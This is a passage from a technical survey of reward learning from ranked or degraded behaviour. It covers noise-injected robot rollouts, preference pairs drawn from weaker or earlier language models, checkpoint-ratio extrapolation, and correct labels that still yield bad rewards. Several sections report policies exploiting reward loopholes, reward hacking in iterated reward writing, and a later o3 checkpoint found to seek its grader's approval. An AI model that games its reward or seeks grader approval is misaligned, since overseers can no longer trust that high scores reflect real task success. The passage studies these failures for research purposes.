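| AIRL | SSRR | 0.917 | 0.813 | 0.615 |
| Noisy-AIRL | D-REX | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.199 |
| Noisy-AIRL | SSRR | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

D-REX as published uses the clone and SSRR as published uses Noisy-AIRL, so the main comparison is between the first row and the last. (The 0.797 given for D-REX on Hopper in the SSRR paper's introduction is its result with AIRL rollouts.) On the same cloned rollouts, SSRR is hardly better than D-REX on any task. On Hopper, both methods fail with the clone and succeed with AIRL, so nearly all of the improvement comes from having a better policy to degrade. The S-curve makes a large difference only on Ant, and only with rollouts from AIRL or Noisy-AIRL.

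The Hopper result also casts some doubt on the earlier result from Brown and colleagues. In the standard version of Hopper, a rollout ends when the robot falls. Chen and colleagues turned this rule off because ending rollouts at a fall makes the true return almost proportional to rollout length, so a constant reward of 1 would correlate with it almost perfectly. An agent trained on that constant reward would learn to hop forward, since the robot can't stay up by standing still. Brown and colleagues did not run their survival control on Hopper, so part of their improvement on that task may come from the link between return and rollout length.

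SSRR's policies scored 2,853 on HalfCheetah, 3,298 on Hopper and 3,944 on Ant. On the same tasks, D-REX's policies scored 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185, and the best demonstrations scored 1,085, 1,253 and 1,202. For each method, Chen and colleagues picked the one of five learned rewards that correlated best with the true reward, which a designer without the true reward could not do.

### Topspin

Chen and colleagues also tried SSRR on a physical robot arm, Sawyer, playing table tennis. A person moved the arm by hand through five topspin strokes, which returned the ball rather slowly and with little spin. The researchers then added zero to eight random bumps to the speed commands, because replacing joint speeds with random ones would not have given a smooth movement. They saw the strokes get clearly worse as they added more bumps.

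The SSRR policy returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did. The ball's downward acceleration, used as the measure of spin, increased by 14%. The abstract reports 40% more topspin, presumably after subtracting gravity, which is the same for every ball. The policy returned the ball 75% of the time, compared with 20% for AIRL alone.

This is good evidence that deliberate degradation can work outside a simulator. But the averages for speed and spin cover only ten successful strokes, so we can't tell from them whether the policy played better than the person. A player who hits harder but misses one ball in four isn't necessarily better. The researchers did not run D-REX on the robot, so we also can't tell whether fitting the curve was necessary.

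### A straight line works too

Li and colleagues agree that D-REX should use the size of the noise gap, but they assume that the difference in return between two policies is proportional to how differently the policies act. For two noisy versions of one clone, the difference in how they act is proportional to the difference in noise level. Return would then fall in a straight line as noise increases, but Chen and colleagues measured S-curves.

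Their theoretical support for this is weak. They prove that the difference in return can't exceed a multiple of the difference between the policies, but an upper limit does not make the two proportional. The limit is also very loose. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the multiple is 20,000, so a noise gap of 0.1 allows a difference in return of 2,000, while the largest possible difference is 200.

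The method applies the assumption loosely, without requiring the predicted returns to differ by any particular amount. The noise gap only sets how similar the network's internal representations of two snippets should be, while the usual ranking loss determines which snippet is better. The network also takes in several steps at a time instead of scoring each one separately.

On HalfCheetah, averaged over three runs, their policy scored 4,956, against 1,991 for SSRR and 1,724 for D-REX. On Hopper, the scores were 2,073, 1,477 and 1,316, in the same order. Without the noise gap, the HalfCheetah score fell to 1,898, so the gap accounted for most of the gain there. On Pong, leaving it out raised the score slightly, from 17.8 to 19.8. On Q*bert, the full method scored 125,903 and D-REX 21,934, but both policies used the loophole, so the higher score is weak evidence of the reward's quality.

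Li and colleagues also measured the correlation between learned and true returns on HalfCheetah. It was 0.989 for their reward and 0.986 for SSRR's, yet one policy scored two and a half times as much as the other. Correlation is therefore a poor guide to how well a policy trained on a reward will perform.

Assuming that return falls in a straight line and assuming that it falls in an S-curve both led to better policies than D-REX, though the two assumptions can't both be right. This suggests that the exact shape is not very important. Cui and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 study of SSRR. As Li and colleagues summarise it, policies outperform the demonstrator mainly because of the rule that noise makes performance worse, and the particular form of the reward matters less. If so, the method depends on whether that rule is true.

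### When noise gives the wrong order

The rule fails completely if the clone is worse than random, because more noise then improves it and every label is backwards. Brown and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, but checking that assumption means comparing the clone with random behaviour, using either the true reward or someone who can recognise good behaviour.

A more common problem is noise that makes no difference. A follow-up paper, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021), describes a robot that stands idle for the first two seconds of a demonstration. Random actions then do almost no harm, but the same level of noise during a difficult manoeuvre may ruin it. A reward fitted to snippets from the idle period can only penalise twitching, which is harmless if the best policy is smooth but misleading if the task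 calls for sudden movements.

Noise also can't produce the full range of bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues point out that a random policy for a simulated cheetah stays roughly where it is, while a policy that runs backwards does worse. Adding noise to a forward-running clone slows it until it makes no progress, but doesn't make it run steadily backwards. A reward for speed in either direction would therefore rank all the noisy rollouts correctly, and an agent trained on it might run backwards and still receive full reward.

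The most serious failures are the demonstrator's systematic mistakes. *Imitating the Imperfect* argues that real bad behaviour usually has a pattern, as when a person struggles with one skill but does not act randomly in general. According to its supplement, performance in complex tasks also may not fall steadily as noise increases.

Suppose a person steers a delivery robot through a doorway and always scrapes the left side of the frame. A policy cloned from these demonstrations learns to scrape it too. Random actions push the robot off this path, so some of the noisier rollouts miss the frame, and scraping is most common in the rollouts with the highest labels. Brown and colleagues argue that features more common in noise-free rollouts are probably good. By that reasoning, the reward will favour scraping the frame, and more rollouts would only make the pattern clearer.

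### Making the learner worse instead

In the 2021 follow-up, Chen and colleagues aimed for more realistic failures with a method called S3RR, which replaces random actions with policies that learned badly. They made these policies by giving AIRL fewer demonstrations, a smaller network, or a stronger penalty on the network's weights, which pushes many of them towards zero. The rest of the method is the same as SSRR, but S3RR takes more compute because each level of degradation requires its own AIRL training run.

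| Method | HalfCheetah: correlation | HalfCheetah: policy score | Ant: correlation | Ant: policy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| Smaller network | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| Penalty on weights | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| SSRR (noise) | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |

On HalfCheetah, the penalty on weights led to a score more than six times the best demonstration's 1,246. The comparison with SSRR is less exact because the SSRR scores come from the earlier paper, which used different demonstrations. On Ant, all three new methods produced policies that scored below the demonstrations' average of 1,298.

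The assumed order was wrong in one case. Chen and colleagues investigated why the weight penalty did so poorly on Ant and found that the AIRL policy performed well with a penalty of 1 or 100 but acted randomly with a penalty of 10. The method had labeled the policy with the penalty of 100 as the worst of all. A stronger penalty does not reliably produce a worse policy, and nobody would have noticed the error from the labels alone.

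A reward that ranks rollouts well can still produce a poor policy. Training on fewer demonstrations gave a correlation of 0.936 on HalfCheetah, almost the same as SSRR's, but the resulting policy scored lower than the average demonstration. On Ant the correlation was 0.941, and that policy failed too. Chen and colleagues conclude that probably no single way of degrading a policy suits every task. That seems right, and it is a practical problem because anyone without the true reward can't find out which way suits their task.

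### Bad behaviour that nobody had to manufacture

Another way to avoid unrealistic failures is to collect demonstrations from several people of different ability and work out what each person does well. *Imitating the Imperfect* does this without preference labels or known skill levels. It assumes each demonstrator mixes good and bad actions in a different proportion. A network learns to predict which demonstrator produced each action. The method then alternates between scoring the actions and estimating each demonstrator's share of good ones, until the actions separate into two groups.

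But nothing in the data shows which group is the good one. The method can get them the wrong way round, and an agent trained on the result would prefer the bad actions. The solution is to ask an expert about a few recorded actions and swap the groups if necessary. The main experiments used five questions, and a single question worked about as well. D-REX gets this information without an expert by assuming that noise makes behavior worse, so the information is only as reliable as that assumption.

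The experiments simulated six demonstrators by mixing actions from an early and a final checkpoint of one training run. Knowing which checkpoint came later would therefore have identified the good group just as well as asking the expert. In the harder test, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions came from the final checkpoint. On Ant, the new policy scored 5,932, compared with 1,473 for behavioural cloning and 6,766 for the final checkpoint.

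The method is very good at finding a small amount of competent behaviour in a large amount of poor behaviour. It did not beat the final checkpoint on any of the four tasks, so this result does not show extrapolation. The test was also easier than real life, because all six demonstrators shared the same good policy and the same bad one, whereas real people make different mistakes. The paper criticises D-REX's assumption but doesn't test D-REX on the same data, so it leaves open how much the assumption hurts performance in practice.

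### Checking a written reward against noisy copies

Degraded recordings can also be used to choose between reward functions instead of training one. In *PROF*, Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025) ask a language model to write reward functions as code, based on a description of the task. They must then pick the best candidate without running a robot. They argue that a good reward function should score an expert recording above both the other recordings in the dataset and noisy copies of that expert recording.

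Each candidate gets a score between 0 and 1. Half the score is the share of other recordings that don't beat the expert, and the other half is the share of 10,000 noisy copies that don't. Both halves allow a tolerance of 1%, because other recordings may be just as good as the expert's. The language model then compares the candidates with the highest and lowest scores and suggests improvements to the better one.

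Unlike D-REX, Sun and colleagues add noise by changing the numbers in the recording without running a policy, so a noisy copy shows slightly wrong joint angles and motor commands but none of their consequences, such as a stumble. They also leave the last step of each recording unchanged, because that step often decides whether the task succeeded, and a small change there could reverse the outcome and make the label wrong.

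Even a useless reward can get a perfect score of 1. Suppose all recordings have the same length, and a candidate gives a reward of 1 for every step. The expert, the other recordings and all the noisy copies then have the same return, and the tolerance counts every tie in the expert's favour. The method therefore depends heavily on the language model to write sensible candidates.

Sun and colleagues used the winning code, chosen from GPT-4o's candidates, to label every step in each dataset, then trained policies on the labeled data. Over nine datasets of simulated running and hopping, the normalised scores totalled 725, against 692 for the same algorithm with the true reward. On six datasets in which a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze, the totals were 409 and 378 respectively. The selection did use the true reward once, because the expert in each dataset was the recording with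 the highest true return.

Performance peaked after one round of improvement on the running tasks and after two in the mazes, then fell. Because the method keeps all earlier candidates, the winning score cannot fall from one round to the next, even as the policies get worse. Sun and colleagues suggest that the language model runs out of useful information and that further rounds risk reward hacking.

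## Language models: earlier and weaker versions as the worse answer

Random actions make a robot run badly, which gives a useful worse example, but random words turn an answer into gibberish, and a language model learns little by preferring prose to gibberish. Researchers therefore usually take the worse answer from an earlier checkpoint or a smaller related model. Most train on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward network.

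### The model's own answers on the losing side

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), from 2024, was an early method of this kind. The better answer in each pair comes from an existing dataset, and the worse one comes from the current model. After each round of training, the new model writes the worse answers for the next round. Nobody compares the two answers, because SPIN assumes the dataset's answer is better. As a result, SPIN can't improve the model further once it writes like the dataset.

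In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran SPIN as a baseline on Llama 3.1 8B. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4o judges how often a model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4. The starting model won 5.96% of comparisons, and over four rounds of SPIN the win rate stayed between 4.72% and 6.83%. The starting model had already trained on 5,000 answers from the collection SPIN used, so it may have had little left to learn from the rest.

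Self-rewarding training, also from 2024, avoids the ceiling by taking both answers from the current model. The model writes several answers to each prompt and scores them out of five, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a pair. But the worst answers improve along with the best. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs, the gap between the better and worse answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size over four rounds.

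They explain why this matters with the gradient of the DPO loss. If $y_w$ is the better answer, $y_l$ the worse one and $\hat r$ the gap between their implicit rewards, the gradient is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\Big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big).$$

The last bracket is the difference between two directions, one that makes $y_w$ more likely and one that makes $y_l$ more likely. If the answers are near-paraphrases, the two directions are nearly the same and their difference is close to zero. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. The constant depends on the pair, so the theorem doesn't imply that training must stall. In their runs, self-rewarding kept improving on AlpacaEval through all four rounds.

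### Holding the worse answer in the past

Their remedy uses three versions of the model. In each round, the current model and the initial model each write seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and the current model scores all fourteen answers to each prompt. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen answer, and the lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model, one step ahead of the current one, which writes seven more answers to each prompt. The best of these replaces the chosen answer if it scores higher. The current model then trains on the upgraded pairs, and the temporary model is not used again.

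The table shows AlpacaEval win rates for Llama 3.1 8B. Each round of the full method trains two models, so two of its rounds take about as much training as four rounds of the other methods.

| Round | Current model only | With the past model | With past and future models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.99 | 11.61 | 19.07 |
| 2 | 15.71 | 19.69 | 29.44 |
| 3 | 17.08 | 27.20 | – |
| 4 | 19.69 | 29.06 | – |

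Nearly all of the final improvement comes from the past model. It raises the win rate from 19.69% to 29.06%, while the future model adds only 0.38 points for the same amount of training, or 2.2 points with a correction for answer length. In the first round the past and current models are identical, so the only change is that the worst answer comes from fourteen candidates instead of seven, which has little effect. The advantage appears in the second round and grows in the third, as the two models diverge.

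These results are weaker evidence for time-based ordering than they look, because the labels still come from a judge. The method never uses a high-scoring initial answer as the rejected one, and it discards a pair if the chosen answer doesn't score higher. The judge is the current model, which first learned to score from 1,871 examples in which GPT-4o and human raters agreed on the ranking. Wang and colleagues got better results from a larger outside judge than from self-scoring. They did not test time-based ordering alone, by removing the scores and assuming that every initial answer is worse.

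The gains also vary a lot by model. The win rate almost doubled for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 18.14% to 35.90%, but rose by less than a point for Llama 3.1 70B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, it rose from 3.42% to 8.20%, while the length-corrected rate only went from 3.37% to 3.41%, so the model seems to have learned mainly to write longer answers.

### Two weak answers can improve a stronger model

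If a model learns mostly from the contrast between two answers, the better answer may not have to be very good. Geng and colleagues call this the delta learning hypothesis, where the delta is the difference in quality between the two answers. They propose that training on pairs can improve a model beyond the quality of the chosen answers, even when imitating those answers would make it worse.

In their experiment with bold headings, for example, the model learned to write 81 headings from pairs whose better answers had only three, while imitating those three-heading answers lowered its average from 5.9 headings to 4.4.

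A second controlled experiment tested general quality. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the better answers to 50,000 prompts, a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote the worse ones, and the 8B model then trained on the pairs. The chosen answers were its own, so they were no better than what it could already write. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it only to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. A gain of 0.4 points is small enough to doubt, but the drop with reversed labels makes it more believable.

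The main result concerns the Tülu 3 recipe. For its original preference data, GPT-4o chose among answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, but took both answers in each pair from small models and always labeled the larger model's answer as better.

| Preference data | Benchmark average of the model that wrote the better answers | Tülu's average after training |
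|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several larger models | 63.0 |

The best pair of small models matched the original data, and generating its better answers took about 6% as much computation. Llama 3.2 3B scores slightly lower than the starting Tülu model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (75.7 against 76.0), yet training on its pairs raised the Tülu model's score to 81.5. However, one coding score fell from 86.2 to 84.4.

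Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel the best dataset. Training on its labels led to an average score of 62.9, no better than training on labels based on size. The most important exception here is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The model scored 57.7 with size-based labels and 62.4 with GPT-4o's, so size seems to be a worse guide to truthfulness than to general ability.

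### How much the chosen answer matters

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for every pair of models in the Qwen 2.5 family, to separate the effect of the quality gap between two answers from the effect of the chosen answer's own quality. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answer mattered until it reached roughly the level of the model in training, and very little after that. DPO on answers from the 3B model even beat training to imitate answers from the 72B model.

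A reliable difference between the two answers matters more than an excellent chosen answer, but only within limits. Pairs whose better answers came from the 1.5B model helped less than the gap between their answers predicted, probably because that model is so much weaker than Tülu. Training on pairs that preferred the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model left Tülu worse than it was before. In those runs, DPO lowered the probability of both answers. Geng and colleagues suspect that when even the rejected answer is far better than anything the model writes, training teaches the model to avoid good answers.

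They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers, and a model answers yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and the ideal weights. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of that angle, so that 1 means perfect and 0 means no better than chance. A student with cosine $\alpha_0$ trains to prefer the answers of a better teacher, $\alpha_c$, over those of a worse one, $\alpha_r$. If $d$ is large enough and training stops at the right time, the student very probably improves whenever

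$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle.$$

Here $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the models' errors, the parts of their weights at right angles to the ideal (after scaling each model's weights to length 1). The left side is the useful signal. The right side measures whether the better teacher shares the student's errors more than the worse teacher does.

If the student's cosine is 0.8 and the teachers' are 0.5 and 0.3, the student is right about 80% of the time and the teachers about 67% and 60%. The left side of the condition is $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, the right side is typically around 0.006 in 10,000 dimensions, so two teachers much worse than the student will improve the student. In 100 dimensions, the right side is typically around 0.06, and the condition fails about one time in eight.

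Real language models don't make independent errors, because they learn from much the same text. In this example, the condition fails if the better teacher's weights extend as little as 0.15 further than the worse teacher's in the direction of the student's error. If larger models in a family are more long-winded, and the student is already too long-winded, labels based on size can make the student more so, even though the larger model is better overall.

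### Adoption, and a test with smaller gains

At least one major open model has adopted part of the idea. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of fully open language models, describes preference training as a way to add ability as well as match human taste. Its developers found that training their reasoning model to imitate more of Qwen3 32B's reasoning made it worse. The model improved when they paired the same reasoning with much poorer answers and trained on the contrast. They still took the preferred answers from a strong model, so they adopted the emphasis on contrast without giving up strong supervision.

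*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports much smaller gains. On Qwen2 1.5B Instruct, a mixed preference dataset raised the average of seven benchmarks by 3.18 points. Pairs that preferred Qwen3 4B responses over Qwen3 0.6B responses raised it by only 0.15, and pairs that preferred Qwen3 32B over 0.6B by 0.17. Pairs from OLMo 2 models raised it by 1.32. The mixed dataset was built for a different model, OLMo 2 1B, but even on that model the two sets of Qwen3 pairs raised the average by only 0.46 and 0.67 points.

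The paper's subtitle points to "single-pair generator biases". When only two models write the answers, any habit that distinguishes them predicts the label as well as quality does. This can't be the whole explanation, because Geng and colleagues also used a single pair of models for each dataset and matched Tülu. But it does mean that success with one pair doesn't guarantee success with another.

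### Recognising the writer

A flexible reward model fits such labels best by identifying which model wrote each answer. As with two noise levels, the loss is lowest when the predicted reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the favoured model's probability of writing the answer to the other model's. The only information about quality in the labels comes from the choice of which model to favour.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, made a training task out of this recognition, which they call POLAR. Their reward model reads a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and gives the candidate a score $r$. For each training example, one policy writes two answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and another policy writes $b$. The loss is

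$$-\log \sigma\big(r(a_1, a_2) - r(a_1, b)\big),$$

where the first answer in each bracket is the reference. The score should be higher when the same policy wrote both. The policies come at random from a large pool of language models, so the examples cost nothing to label.

Telling policies apart in this way doesn't rank them, because swapping the two policies gives an equally valid example. If the reference comes from a careless model, the reward model learns to score another careless answer above a careful one. Dou and colleagues therefore add a second stage in which people rank three answers. The best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst.

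After both stages, the 7B version of POLAR predicted preferences on science and technical questions with 81.0% accuracy, compared with 54.8% for earlier reward models. On creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on POLAR's scores, its average across 20 benchmarks rose from 47.36% to 56.33%. The first stage evidently teaches useful distinctions, though part of POLAR's advantage may come from the reference answer, which ordinary reward models don't have.

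One could build time-based ordering into POLAR by using a later checkpoint's answers as the references. POLAR would then give the highest reward to answers that resemble that checkpoint's. A policy that surpassed the checkpoint would answer differently and lose reward, so this method could help a policy match the checkpoint but not surpass it.

### Damaging a good answer

Another way to keep the writer's habits out of the comparison is to make the worse answer by editing the better one. An engineer can insert a bug into a working program and rank the original higher, without using a second model. The bug must be the only difference between the two programs. If the broken version contains a comment about the bug, or lacks the original's comments, a reward model can pick the right program from the comments alone. Stripping the comments from both versions removes the easiest clues.

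Correct labels alone don't stop a reward model from using such clues. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *RIGHTDIFF* that reward models that write out their reasons may learn to choose by length or formatting and then invent plausible criteria to justify the choice. In training, they reward a verdict only if it is correct and the stated differences match a checked list. Their 8B model averaged 81.1% on two tests of reward models, compared with 79.6% for GPT-4o. But it was right only 63.2% of the time on the code section of the test designed to resist style clues.

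The cleanest study of deliberately damaged text uses image captions. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) took captions from the web and changed one fact in each, such as the colour of a fence. They then trained a reward to score the original above the edited copy. The reward is a weighted sum of a frozen vision-language model's internal values, with 2,048 weights for the smallest model. Making 22,000 pairs took ten seconds on one processor core. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the reward beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench, a test of judging answers about images.

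Pairs built with less care gave poor results. When the worse caption belonged to another image, the reward separated 99% of its training pairs but did worse on a benchmark than the model had before any training. Li and colleagues also tried SPIN's arrangement, with human captions as the better side and a model's captions for the same images as the worse side. That reward was right only 36% of the time on a benchmark, and when used to choose among several captions, it consistently favoured those that mentioned more objects absent from the picture. Human and machine captions differ in length and style as well as accuracy, and the reward learned all of those differences.

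Even clean edits only partly determine what the reward learns. Li and colleagues split the edits into two groups, according to whether another vision model could detect them, and trained one reward on each. The two rewards did about equally well on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging invented details. Both had learned to measure how little an answer resembles an edited caption, which is different from how accurate it is. To reduce invented details in practice, the researchers had to retrain the reward on the model's own mistakes, which automatic checkers found. The retrained reward was better at reducing invented details but scored lower on every benchmark.

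### Using the change itself as a reward

When both versions of a language model are available, the reward doesn't have to be fitted to pairs of answers. The exact probability that each model would write a given answer is easy to compute, so the reward can be the logarithm of the ratio of the later model's probability to the earlier model's. If the later model was trained to the optimum by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for diverging from the earlier model, this log ratio equals the training reward up to a scale factor and a constant for each prompt, by the same algebra as in DPO.

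Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, multiply this reward by a factor $\lambda$ and train a student to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\lambda \log \frac{\pi_{\text{late}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{early}}(y \mid x)}\right] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{early}}\big),$$

where the last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the earlier model. Up to a constant, the best policy is

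$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{late}}(y \mid x) + (\lambda - 1)\log \frac{\pi_{\text{late}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{early}}(y \mid x)}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the student copies the later model, and with a larger $\lambda$ it extends the change from the earlier model to the later one. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the earlier model gives the right one 40% of the time and the later model 60%. The student's target is then 65% at $\lambda = 1.25$ and 69% at $\lambda = 1.5$.

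Yang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 4B. Reinforcement learning had produced a later model that averaged 46.0% on four sets of competition mathematics problems, up from 15.4% for the original. Students that started from the original model reached 46.5% when trained with $\lambda = 1$ and 48.0% with $\lambda = 1.25$. The later model reached only 46.9% after another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, so the student gained more from extrapolation than the later model did from extra training. In programming, the later model scored 61.2% and the $\lambda = 1.25$ student scored 62.1%.

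Extrapolation can work without any training. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the raw scores two checkpoints give each possible next token (a word or part of one) and extends the line between them. For each token, this is the same formula with a different name for $\lambda$. The combined model averaged 46.7% on mathematics and programming tests, compared with 44.8% for a model given the standard training.

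### Passing on the change without the model

The ratio can also improve a model that is already better than both checkpoints. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5B model that reinforcement learning had improved from 28.5% to 51.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and used it to train a 7B model that already scored 56.7%. Training the 7B model to copy the small model lowered its score to about 50%. Training it on the small model's ratio, with a penalty for moving away from its own starting point, raised its score to 63.1%.

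As in the delta learning result, the difference between two weak models helped where imitation hurt. The transfer itself also takes little compute. Reinforcement learning on 32 processors took about 160 hours for the small model and 320 hours for the large one, while transferring the change took about four hours on eight. For the same number of reinforcement learning steps, the transfer produced a better 7B model than direct training did. The ratio from the checkpoint at 300 steps gave a weaker signal than ratios from later checkpoints.

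Feng and colleagues also found that a higher reward did not reliably mean a better model. When they trained on answers of up to 6,000 tokens instead of 2,000, the student moved further in the small model's direction but scored 45.6% instead of 48.8%. They suspect that the later parts of long answers are unlike the small models' training data, which makes the ratio between the models large but meaningless there.

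### Where extrapolation breaks down

Scaling the ratio makes such errors worse. At $\lambda = 1.5$, Yang and colleagues' student models became unstable and scored lower. Their answers also grew longer as $\lambda$ increased, possibly because the ratio favours longer answers.

This can happen with rare tokens. Suppose that, through some accident of training, the earlier model gives a useless token a probability of 0.01% and the later model gives it 1%. The later model rarely writes the token, so the error does little harm. But the ratio is 100, so the student's target for that token is about 3% at $\lambda = 1.25$ and 9% at $\lambda = 1.5$. Over thousands of tokens, that is enough to ruin many answers. *REOPD* (2026) makes the same criticism of a uniform scale and adds that $\lambda$ must be retuned for every setting.

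Fang, Wang and Pei (2026), in *D²-OPD*, limit how far the target can move from the later model at each token. If $\epsilon$ is the largest allowed divergence and the later model gives a set of tokens a total probability $\rho$, the target can give that set at most

$$\frac{\epsilon + \log 2}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.001$, the limit on the probability is about 11%, which is loose, but without it the probability could approach 100%. In one test on mathematics problems, the student model averaged 47.2%, 9.45 points above the best competing method. The limit accounts for only part of that gain, because the method also changes the direction of the extrapolation and the training loss.

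Another weakness is that the ratio compares only two moments in training. If the first half of training raises a token's log-probability by 2 and the second half lowers it by 1, the total change is 1, the same as if each half had raised it by 0.5. *Waypoint-OPD* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a third checkpoint from the middle of the run to tell these cases apart. At each point in an answer, it measures how closely the early and late changes agree in direction across the 16 most likely tokens. It reduces the reward where agreement is weak and removes it where the changes are opposed.

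With an 8B student, this raised the average on seven mathematics tests from 54.0% to 56.1%. Assigning the same reductions to random places in the answers lowered the average to 51.2%, so the gain depends on where the two halves of training disagree. The improvement held for two larger students and for programming. Anyone who relies on training order can run this check with one more saved checkpoint and no judge.

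The check can detect a change that training later reversed, but not a bad habit that grew steadily, because the early and late changes would then agree. These experiments provide little evidence about that danger, because they measured success on problems with checkable answers, and most of the later models had trained on a reward for getting such answers right. If a later model has instead learned to seek its grader's approval, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found when comparing a later checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 with an earlier one, a $\lambda$ above 1 will strengthen that tendency too.

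## Diagnostic experiments: accurate rankings that produce bad rewards

Wrong labels can explain why a reward learned from training order leads to a bad policy, but a reward learned from correct labels can fail too. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He, Brown and colleagues used the true reward to label every pair of rollouts. The rewards they fitted predicted those labels well, but the policies trained on them still failed.

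### Correct labels and failed policies

Tien and colleagues used three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and ran it at six noise levels, from no random actions to only random actions. D-REX makes its rollouts the same way, but it also takes its labels from the noise levels. They compared every pair of 324 rollouts, for a total of 52,326 comparisons, and tested the fitted reward on 1,770 pairs from 60 other rollouts.

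The table compares a policy trained on the learned reward with one trained on the true reward. The last two columns show each policy's score under the learned reward.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success: learned-reward policy | Success: true-reward policy | Learned return: learned-reward policy | Learned return: true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
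| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

They call this reward misidentification, meaning that a learned reward has a low error on held-out preferences but produces poor behaviour when a policy optimises it. The last two columns show that reinforcement learning did not cause this. On all three tasks, the competent policy scored lower on the learned reward than the policy trained on it. If reinforcement learning had failed to find a good policy for that reward, the competent policy would have scored higher.

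### Behind the patient's head

The feeding robot shows how this happens. Let $d$ be the spoon's front-to-back position minus the mouth's, so $d$ is negative while the spoon is in front of the face. Apart from its other terms, the true reward is $-|d|$, which is highest when the spoon is at the mouth. The learned reward was closer to $d$.

The true and learned rewards are equal while the spoon is in front of the face. Both are −0.4 when it is 40 centimetres short of the mouth and −0.1 when it is 10 centimetres short. Nearly all the recorded rollouts approached from the front, so the two formulas rank almost every pair identically, including the test pairs. But when the spoon is behind the head, at $d = 0.3$, the true reward is −0.3 and the learned reward is +0.3, which is higher than the reward for perfect feeding. A policy that maximises the learned reward therefore keeps moving the spoon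 after it passes the mouth.

Tien and colleagues found the error by measuring how the learned reward changes when each input changes slightly. The slope with respect to $d$ stayed positive almost throughout, but a correct reward's slope would turn negative as soon as the spoon passed the mouth.

In Reacher, the policy folded its arm and spun very fast. Joint speed correlated slightly with true reward in the recordings, and the network had given speed a small positive weight. Suppose that weight is 0.01. If speeds in the recordings differ by at most 10, speed changes the reward by at most 0.1 per step, which seldom affects the order of two rollouts. An arm spinning at 500 receives a reward of 5 per step from speed, far more than it loses by missing the target. The network had correctly ranked rollouts with a folded arm below ones that reached the target, but the arm never spun that fast in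 any of those rollouts.

More data didn't reliably improve the policy. As the number of Reacher comparisons increased from 780 to 52,326, test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. With more Feeding data, success rose from 6% to 60%.

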